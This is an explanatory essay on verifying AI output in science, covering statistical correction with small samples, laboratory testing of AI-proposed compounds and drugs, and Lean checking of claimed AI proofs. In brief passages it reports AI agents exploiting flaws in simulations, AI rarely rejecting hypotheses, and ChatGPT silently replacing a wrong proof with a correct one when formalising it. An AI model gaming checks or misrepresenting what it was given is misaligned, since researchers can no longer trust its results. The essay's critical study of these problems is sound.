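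Sagadinov and colleagues fixed this by taking predictions whose true structures were known and measuring what share passed a given quality standard at each score. Scientists can then use the results to convert a new score into a probability of passing. The ranking of the predictions stays the same, apart from ties. But when the team applied the results from one collection of proteins to another, the probabilities were worse than the raw scores on two of the three standards. About 30 measured structures from the new collection were enough to improve on the raw scores in one of the two accuracy tests, though results on the other test improved more slowly.

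Another possible warning sign is disagreement between repeated predictions. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines this in seven models by running each several times and comparing the predicted structures. This check is easy to do because it needs no measurements. However, agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is right. In one of the paper's examples, all 25 AlphaFold 3 predictions are wrong.

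### Correcting an average with a small sample

If a scientist wants an average or a total, there is a good way to use imperfect predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. The scientist averages the predictions over a large set of items, measures a small random sample properly, and uses the sample to find out how far the predictions are off on average. Subtracting that error gives the corrected estimate:

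corrected estimate = average prediction in the large set − (average prediction in the sample − average measurement in the sample).

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of newspaper articles about migration mention crime. A language model marks 30% of 10,000 articles as mentioning it. She then draws another 200 articles at random from the same archive and has both the model and trained readers label them. The model marks 62 (31%) and the readers mark 52 (26%). The model's estimate is therefore about 5 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from the original 30% gives a corrected estimate of 25%.

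To find the uncertainty, she needs to know how often the model and the readers disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 200 articles, or 10%. The model must then have wrongly marked 15 and missed 5, which gives the net excess of 10. If each wrongly marked article counts as +1, each missed one as −1 and the rest as 0, these errors have an average of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The model's labels in the large set have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

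√(0.0975/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.023.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's labels only | 30% | 0.005 | 29% to 31% |
| Readers' labels only | 26% | 0.031 | 20% to 32% |
| Model's labels, corrected | 25% | 0.023 | 21% to 29% |

The model's labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it is misleading because its standard error covers only the chance variation in which articles were in the set and treats every label as correct. The corrected estimate is less precise but accounts for the model's mistakes. It is also more precise than an estimate from the readers' labels alone, which would need about 380 labeled articles to match it. If each article takes ten minutes to read, the corrected estimate saves about 30 hours.

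The gain is useful but far smaller than one might expect from 10,000 extra labels. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 articles in the sample. Having the model label a million articles instead of 10,000 would only reduce the standard error from 0.0226 to 0.0221. To halve the standard error from 0.0226, the researcher would need readers to label about 920 articles.

The gain also depends on how accurate the model is. If it disagreed with the readers on 20% of the articles and its estimate were still 5 points too high, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.032, slightly larger than without the model. Statisticians can avoid this loss by giving poor predictions less weight, but then the predictions contribute little.

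When a scientist is estimating an average, the work of checking doesn't have to grow with the amount of AI output, although the verification view assumes it does. The same 200 articles would be enough for an archive of ten thousand or ten million. At ten minutes each, they take about 33 hours to read, while reading all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. Checking a sample can replace checking everything, as long as the sample is random and comes from the population the scientist is studying.

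### When checking a sample is not enough

Those two conditions are easy to break. The researcher might check 200 articles from the newspaper whose archive is easiest to search. If that paper has a plain style and the model's estimate is only 1 point too high for it, she will report 29% instead of 25%. She couldn't detect the mistake from her calculation, since the standard error would look as good as before. Checking only the cases where the model's confidence appears low causes a similar problem. To avoid it, she would also have to sample the other cases and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

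A sample from the wrong population fails in the same way, which is why the study by Sagadinov and colleagues could not use the first collection's probabilities for the second. Sometimes it is impossible to sample the right population. Nobody can randomly sample next year's patients today, and a model of an extinct animal's proteins may have no living population to test it on.

Comparing groups requires a hand-labelled sample from each group. In the example of the two parties, the model marked 24.8% of all speeches as hostile, but the true share was 20%. Subtracting the average excess of 4.8 points from both parties would give 14.8% for Party A and 25.2% for Party B, which leaves the false gap unchanged. The political scientist would have to measure the error separately in each party, which would take about twice as many hand-labelled speeches for equally precise corrections.

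Rare events are even harder to check. Suppose 1 article in 1,000 calls for violence. A random sample of 200 articles has about an 82% chance of containing no such article. Even if the model and the readers agree on all 200, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 1.5%, which is 15 times the share of articles that call for violence.

She can do better by checking every article that the model flags. Of 10,000 articles, 10 call for violence. If the model finds half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, she has about 105 articles to read, of which 5 call for violence. The other 5 are among the nearly 9,900 articles the model didn't flag. If she reads 200 of those at random, she has only about a 10% chance of finding one or more. So she can learn with little work how many of the flagged articles are genuine, but finding out how many the model missed may take almost as much work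 as not using the model at all.

The correction also doesn't show which individual predictions are right. In the migration example, 47 of the 62 sampled articles that the model marked as mentioning crime (about 76%) did mention it. That is good enough for estimating a share, but a researcher who wants to criticise a particular newspaper for a particular article has to read it. Similarly, 10% of AlphaFold's most confident positions are off by more than 2 Å, but a chemist can't tell from that figure whether the pocket she is working on is affected. If she is about to spend a year on that pocket, she needs to have it measured. The same problem arises in choosing candidates for laboratory tests, since each candidate succeeds or fails separately.

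Finally, the method assumes the sample's measurements are correct. If the trained readers share a misunderstanding of what counts as mentioning crime, the corrected estimate will include their mistake. A second language model would be a poor substitute for the readers, because it might make many of the same errors as the first. Even careful people often disagree about how to label text, so the hand-labelled sample can take a lot of work to get right.

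### Calibrating thermometers and calibrating models

Scientists also check ordinary instruments on a small sample. A laboratory can test a thermometer at a few known temperatures, such as the melting point of ice, and then trust it at the temperatures in between because the liquid inside expands smoothly. The result holds for water, blood or soup because the reading depends on the temperature and hardly at all on the substance. Only a few other things affect the reading, and they are well known.

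A model's errors can depend on almost anything about the input, including the writer's sense of humour or the brand of the scanner. No simple rule predicts the errors in unchecked cases from those in checked ones. Scientists therefore have to calibrate the model for each population and, if it is a language model, for each version, because an update can change the errors without any visible sign.

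The time and money needed to check predictions depend on what has to be measured. Reading two hundred newspaper articles takes a week. The 30 structures that Sagadinov and colleagues needed were already in a public archive, but a scientist who works on an unusual family of proteins may have to pay for new ones. At $100,000 each, the low end of what Kohli describes for a difficult structure, 30 would cost $3 million. Few laboratories would pay that much to learn how far to trust free predictions.

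A chemist can trust a thermometer that costs a few dollars mainly because many people share the cost of calibration. Standards laboratories maintain the reference points, and manufacturers calibrate against them. Scientists who study the same population could similarly share the cost of calibrating models by paying once for a random, carefully measured sample that everyone can test against. They would have to keep the measurements from model developers, because a model trained on the sample will make smaller errors there than elsewhere, and anyone who uses the sample to correct its predictions will correct them too little.

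## What happens when a prediction must be tested in the laboratory?

A small measured sample can correct an average, but it doesn't show which of 500 proposed compounds will work. Someone has to make and test them to find out. Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

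Laboratory work probably can't explain the whole shift. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter of the scientists said physical experiments or data collection held them back, and about a third did in the physical sciences and engineering. Many of the 44% must therefore have meant some other late stage.

A growing backlog also doesn't prove that science is losing anything. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. The backlog matters if it keeps good ideas from being tested, or if scientists can't tell which ideas are good.

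### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Google DeepMind had warned of this problem in July 2026, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. Agents have made conjectures plentiful and fairly easy to produce, but refuting them still takes equipment, people and time. Mathematicians and computer scientists can do much of their testing on a computer, but a biologist with an AI-generated lead for reversing the ageing of cells has to wait for cells to grow.

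Google DeepMind's best-known example of Co-Scientist's work is the question Penadés gave it about drug-resistant bacteria. Levey writes in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team realised it could take years to validate the agent's answers, so they asked a question they had already answered in the laboratory. Penadés has also said that all the pieces of the answer had been published and that the agent put them together. The case shows that Co-Scientist can find a correct hypothesis, but one question can't show how often its top-ranked hypothesis is wrong.

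The other main example did involve new experiments. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two drugs and Co-Scientist proposed three, and his laboratory tested all five on live human liver cells. Neither of his picks helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted liver cell regrowth.

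This is encouraging, but five drugs are a very small sample. If two of the five work, Co-Scientist's three would include both 30% of the time by chance alone. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Peltz chose his two for their prominence in research on the disease, which may not be the best way for an expert to choose. In a similar test on leukaemia, three of five drugs killed cancer cells in the laboratory, but human experts had chosen those five from Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked proposals, so they deserve some of the credit.

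Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in Google's work as largely straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. A laboratory can test such a claim on cells fairly directly. It is harder to test an explanation of why a disease develops, and harder still to show that a drug that works on cells also works in patients.

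Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in arguing that good ideas are now abundant and that slow laboratories are to blame for a shortage of discoveries. In May, it announced that it would offer Co-Scientist to individual researchers through a new tool called Hypothesis Generation. Blaming laboratories also draws attention away from the possibility that many of the ideas are poor. If they are, more laboratory space will mostly produce more negative results.

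### Base rates and the burden of testing

A laboratory's workload depends on how many candidates are good to begin with and on how well a model separates them from the bad ones. In a hypothetical screen of 10,000 compounds, 100 are good. The model finds 90 of them but also wrongly passes 5% of the 9,900 bad ones, which adds 495. The laboratory receives 585 candidates, of which about 15% are good. At 50 tests a month, it needs almost a year to test them all.

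Most of the candidates the model passes on are failures, despite its low error rates, because bad candidates are 99 times as common as good ones at the start. The model keeps 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, which improves the odds by a factor of 18, from 1:99 to 18:99. Bad candidates still outnumber good ones by more than five to one among those it keeps.

| Screening | Tests needed | Good compounds found | Share of tests that succeed | Time at 50 tests a month |
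| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 16.7 years |
| Finds 90% of good candidates, passes 5% of bad ones | 585 | 90 | 15% | 11.7 months |
| Finds 99% of good candidates, passes 5% of bad ones | 594 | 99 | 17% | 11.9 months |
| Finds 90% of good candidates, passes 1% of bad ones | 189 | 90 | 48% | 3.8 months |

With the first model, the laboratory finds 90 good compounds in its first year, compared with about six without it. Cutting the false passes from 5% to 1% lets it find the same 90 in a third of the time. A better model can therefore reduce the burden of testing as well as add to it. The third row shows that this reduction depends on rejecting bad candidates, since finding almost every good one hardly changes the success rate.

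Extra candidates of the same quality would lengthen the backlog without changing how many good compounds the laboratory finds each month. But the extra candidates may be worse, in which case it would find fewer. If only 0.1% of 10,000 candidates were good, the same model would pass about 9 good ones and 500 bad ones, and the laboratory would find less than one good compound a month. The laboratory's success rate would fall by almost 90%, even though the model was just as accurate.

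Nobody knows these rates in advance, so someone has to judge which candidates deserve a test. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Some hypotheses came from the papers and others from AI. If AI rarely rejects a hypothesis, as the title suggests, it will be little help in deciding what to test.

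Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter about AI in science, describes a protein design competition run by Anthropic and Adaptyv in which an AI system follows a prompt to choose which entries get laboratory tests. The organisers published the prompt but no documentation of the software that runs it. Entrants whose designs are rejected can't easily find out whether the judgement was sound, and nobody will learn whether those designs would have worked unless someone tests them.

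A high success rate isn't always a good sign, because a laboratory can raise its rate by testing only ideas that are almost certainly true, and learn very little from them. Gamble reports that about half of the scientists in Google's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Codreanu told Gamble he is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses, but said that someone has to weigh an easy test of a small idea against an expensive test of a valuable one.

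### Did the robots find new materials?

The calculation above assumes that laboratory tests always give the correct result. But in materials science, researchers argued for more than two years over what an automated laboratory had made.

Google DeepMind's GNoME marked 380,000 crystals as stable, which means roughly that each has a lower calculated energy than any mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition. A chemist can't learn from this how to make a compound or whether anyone would want it. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the predictions and, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found little evidence that they were at once new, credible and useful.

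Their criticism concerned a list of predictions, whereas the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, made physical samples. In November 2023 its developers reported in Nature that it had produced 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and the developers had cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which form when X-rays scatter off a crystal.

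Leeman and colleagues re-examined those patterns and concluded that none of the compounds were new. As Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, a predicted crystal is usually *ordered*, with each element in its own set of positions, but in a real sample two elements often share the same positions at random. Chemists may have known this *disordered* version for years. Leeman and colleagues thought about two-thirds of the A-Lab's products were more likely to be known disordered compounds, and that chemists had already reported most of the rest.

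Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can be very hard to tell apart. Di Gianluca and colleagues had this problem with compounds that contain both iron and cobalt. The two elements scatter X-rays almost identically, so the signal that would reveal an ordered arrangement is at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest line. Ordered and disordered models fitted their measurements equally well.

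Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who developed the A-Lab, conceded part of the argument in *Author Correction*. They had meant that the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding the evidence for four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The corrected count is 36 of 57 targets.

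The critics were right about novelty, which was why the original paper attracted so much attention. The claim that the A-Lab can make most of what it attempts has held up better, although its developers count partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The robots made the samples in 17 days, but the correction didn't appear until 2026. Synthesis had become faster, and the delay now came from working out what the samples were and whether anyone had made them before.

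Di Gianluca and colleagues, most of them physicists at the University of Florida, then ran a stricter test. They took 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each one by melting the elements together with an electric arc. The databases rely on quantum-mechanical calculations, and researchers increasingly use AI to propose the structures. Only eight of the 34 compounds formed in an ordered structure at the intended composition, and other chemists had already reported three of those. Three more were entirely new to science. (For the remaining two, earlier work had either listed the composition without a structure or described a closely related compound.)

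Among the failures, 10 targets came out as disordered versions of the predicted material, and 11 separated into a mixture of other substances. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another, so comparing databases would have raised doubts about many of them.

Simple screening would have saved most of the work. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for targets that met three conditions:

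- A machine-learning model gives them less than a 20% chance of being disordered.
- One of the databases, OQMD, lists them as stable.
- A further calculation shows that small vibrations would not make the crystal collapse into another structure.

Eleven targets passed, including all eight successes. Testing only those eleven would have raised the success rate from 24% to 73% and cut the number of attempts from 34 to 11. However, this combination was found using the same 34 results, so it will probably do less well on new compounds.

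Success rates for making predicted materials vary widely in other studies. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of 15. The successful team stayed within one family of compounds that chemists understand well and chose targets that it calculated to be well within the stable range. A success rate from one family could be badly wrong for another.

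### Proteins and drugs

Protein designers can test many candidates at once because laboratories have standard methods for making a protein and measuring whether it binds to a target. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on designs by the company's general language models bind to five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

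| Experiment | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

Base rates partly explain the large difference between the first row and the others. The redesigned proteins were based on proteins that already bound their targets, so the model only had to preserve the binding. A protein designed from scratch has to be made to fit its target, and most random attempts would fail. One success in nine is useful if a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in a batch, but it would be discouraging if each test took a year.

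The 10.9% can't be credited to GPT-6 alone, since specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. 凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because some targets are much harder than others. A newer internal OpenAI model scores 43.7% on a computer benchmark, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, but no laboratory result yet shows that it also does better with real proteins.

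Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, and the later steps are much slower. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that a new drug molecule proposed by an AI agent is only a starting point for staged clinical testing, which can take a decade.

The same paper cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market. It also describes "Eroom's law", named after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Computer chips have improved exponentially for decades, but the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has doubled about every nine years. Trials account for much of the increase, because companies have to recruit and monitor patients and show that a new drug improves on a growing number of existing ones.

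Trials also need volunteers, and their number is limited. AI could make recruitment harder if it leads to treatments for narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer eligible people and researchers would need longer to find enough of them for a reliable result.

Better predictions can still make drug development much cheaper. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, companies pay for ten sets of trials for each approval. If AI raised that to two in ten, they would pay for five, and patients would volunteer for fewer trials of drugs that don't work. Each successful drug would still take just as long to get through its own trials, so AI could lower the cost of developing a drug well before it shortens the time needed.

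### What automated laboratories can do

An automated laboratory uses robots to prepare samples and run measurements, often with software choosing the next experiment. The A-Lab attempted more than three targets a day during its 17-day run and needed no one on duty overnight. It can work this fast because its experiments are similar. The robots weigh, mix and heat powders and then measure the product, and the main changes between targets are the powders and temperatures.

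James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. He also said existing facilities can be prohibitively expensive.

Governments have started to pay for shared laboratories. Google DeepMind notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network and Britain has an £81 million facility called the Materials Innovation Factory. The company recommends public investment and a system for outside researchers to book time. It has also set up a biology laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test ideas from Co-Scientist. Ordinary laboratories could help by renting bench space to people with predictions to test.

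People run the experiments in the biology laboratory that Anthropic announced in September 2026. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said the pattern was reminiscent of the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. One biologist replied in a widely shared post that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Scientists still have to work out what the enzyme does and whether anyone can use it.

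Robots can't speed up the processes they are measuring. In the Florida experiment, melting a sample took only a few bursts of 15 to 30 seconds. Di Gianluca and colleagues then kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, to give the atoms time to settle into the predicted arrangement. In two compounds, the arrangement hadn't appeared after that week. It may never be stable, or it may need longer to form, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. An automated laboratory could fill 50 furnaces at once, but each sample would still need a week of heating.

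Extra laboratory equipment is most useful when experiments are independent. If a biologist has 100 drugs to try on the same cells, robots can test them side by side and finish in about the time one test takes. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, most of the robots will sit idle. Twelve successive three-week rounds take 36 weeks, however many robots there are.

AI might reduce the number of rounds instead. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. If better choices cut the twelve rounds to six, the project would take 18 weeks. This is plausible but difficult in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that biomedical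 tests return results that are sparse, delayed, noisy and only partly informative. An agent that learns by trial and error may get a few dozen results a year from such tests, whereas in mathematics it can score large numbers of candidates almost as soon as it generates them.

Scientists can also try to avoid slow experiments by using existing data or simulating the experiment on a computer, but neither is a full replacement. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that hospital records show which treatments and outcomes occur together but can't by themselves show that one causes the other. Simulations let scientists change one thing at a time, but they are often crude approximations, and agents are good at finding solutions that exploit their flaws. Both methods are better used as filters to reject bad candidates before laboratory testing.

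Physical tests can also get cheaper. Sequencing a human genome now costs several orders of magnitude less than it once did, so biologists can cheaply check predictions about DNA that they couldn't have afforded to check 25 years ago. But drug trials have become more expensive over the same period, and AI companies can't assume that the next important test will get cheaper as sequencing did.

### A cost of AI or a cost of science?

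Scientists had to test their hypotheses long before AI, so counting every slow experiment as part of the work of checking AI is misleading. Peltz had to test the two drugs he picked himself as well as the three Co-Scientist suggested, and both of his own failed.

Whether a laboratory test counts as work spent checking AI depends on what the AI output is for. If a biologist uses a predicted protein structure to avoid measuring the structure, but then has to measure it anyway to be sure, the measurement does count, and it cancels the work the prediction saved. If an agent suggests that a drug might treat fibrosis, the drug needs the same test it would need if a person had suggested it. Gamble points out that in physical fields, checking the model's output means running the experiment.

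Comparing the number of tests per success with and without AI is a reasonable way to tell whether it adds to the burden of testing. Suppose 5% of a laboratory's own ideas work, so it needs an average of 20 tests per success. If 15% of AI's ideas work, it needs fewer than seven. If only 2% work, it needs 50, which is 30 more than without AI. Google's survey can't show which is happening because it didn't measure the quality of the ideas. Experiments like Peltz's, which test human and AI proposals side by side, could show this if they included hundreds of proposals instead of five.

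AI's ideas can also take more work to prepare for testing, even if they succeed as often as human ones. A scientist who has spent months on a hypothesis usually knows its weak points and which experiment would expose them. When an agent supplies 30 hypotheses overnight, someone has to do that thinking afterwards for each promising one. Di Gianluca and colleagues had a similar problem checking whether their compounds were new. They screened out known compounds mainly using the databases' labels, and found only in a later literature search that other chemists had already reported three of the compounds the team made.

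For the verification view, it makes little difference whether laboratories were already full before AI arrived, because a good AI hypothesis that waits three years for a test is delayed just as long either way. The distinction matters more for deciding what to fund. If AI's candidates fail more often than human ones, the money would be better spent on improving screening than on building laboratories to test them all. If they succeed at least as often, the shortage is in laboratory capacity, and expanding it would also help scientists who never use AI.

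## What is left to check when a computer can verify the proof?

A computer can check even an enormous formal proof within hours, and mathematicians don't have to grow cells or heat powders to test an idea. If checking holds science back, mathematics should have sped up more than laboratory science, and in 2026 it did. But mathematicians still have several things to check after the computer has finished.

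### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each follows from a fixed rule. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum, 2*m* + 2*n*, equals 2(*m* + *n*), which is also twice a whole number. In Lean, the author must justify each step with a definition or an earlier theorem, such as the definition of "even" or the rule for taking out a common factor. If she wrote 2(*m* × *n*) by mistake, Lean would reject the proof.

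Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

A small program called the *kernel* does the checking. People and AI systems can use any software to find a proof, because the kernel examines only the finished proof. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the false proof also got past an out-of-date version of nanoda, a separately written checker, through an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed their bug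 within an hour of the report.

They have since added more checkers, because two programs written separately are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its method never accepts a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software used to build and run it could still cause errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche is fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

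Formal proofs were already easy to check years ago, but writing them took a great deal of work. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, and the formal version of that proof took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. If true, this would give the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

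On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many at a page a minute, 40 hours a week, would take two years.

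Computers checked the proof much more quickly. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the checker nanoda accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities had established that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption had been added.

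On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein puts its length at about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. Six checkers accepted the compact edition in a five-hour run.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the draft. Masullo's draft was far shorter than Alpöge's proof and people could read it, but it was harder to check because it wasn't in Lean.

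### Does the formal statement say what the theorem says?

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

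A mistake that made a theorem's formal statement false would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof of almost any claim about all primes.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with Alpöge's release and needed more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that two of them rely on a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros that the hypothesis isn't about. Writing "at least 0" instead of "more than 0" would have made them false. Still, people had to read closely only about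 20 lines and the definitions behind them, and could leave the other 17 million lines to the checkers.

Some theorems take a lot of code just to state. Buzzard says that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the most complicated ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable, but a proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

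Sometimes the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with code, and in about 38 of those cases, or roughly one in eight, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader could have wrongly assumed that the main result of every paper with Lean code had been proved in Lean.

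OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication has a subtler gap between what the paper claims and what the computer checked. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. Many mathematicians believed that the best possible exponent was 2, which would mean only four times the work. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page OpenAI preprint of 24 November that gives the exponent as exactly 9/4, or about 4.8 times the work. Torres reports that the paper's theorem covers methods that use division, while the Lean proof covers only methods that don't. Mathematicians have long known how to remove divisions from many calculations of this kind, so the gap may be small, but the Lean code doesn't close it.

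Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that by 5 December an outside group had rebuilt the code and two checkers had accepted it. These checks confirm the theorem in the code, but not the wider one in the paper. OpenAI's repository still listed the formalisation as "unchecked", and human peer review was outstanding.

A formal proof may differ from the written one even when the two theorems match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean therefore verified the claim, but a reader who saw only that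 result could miss the error in the original proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up". In one place, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't say that the paper is wrong. A mathematician can rely on the main theorem, but has to check that bound separately before using it in another problem. Errors in the written papers seem to be a concern. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that their AI checker found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

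### Does anyone understand it?

Thang Luong of Google DeepMind worries about "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Luong led the work on Aletheia, an AI system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and uses a second component to look for flaws. In February 2026 mathematicians ran the first First Proof challenge, with ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. Google DeepMind reports that Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, which was the best result. Because its proofs were in prose, software such as Lean could not check them, and people who knew the mathematics still had to. Luong wants automated checking that combines Lean's certainty with the flexibility of ordinary language.

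Formal checking would have made the answers easier to judge, but it wouldn't have explained them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The most digested is a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and the least digested is the Riemann proof.

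Mathematicians began working on an explanation almost immediately. According to Torres, three of them proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to coordinate the checking and turn the Lean code into a readable proof. They also want to trace the proof's links to earlier work and explore its new ideas. Rubinstein used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide within two days. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 claims that it doesn't prove. These gaps affect only the explanation, because the Lean code proves the theorem in full.

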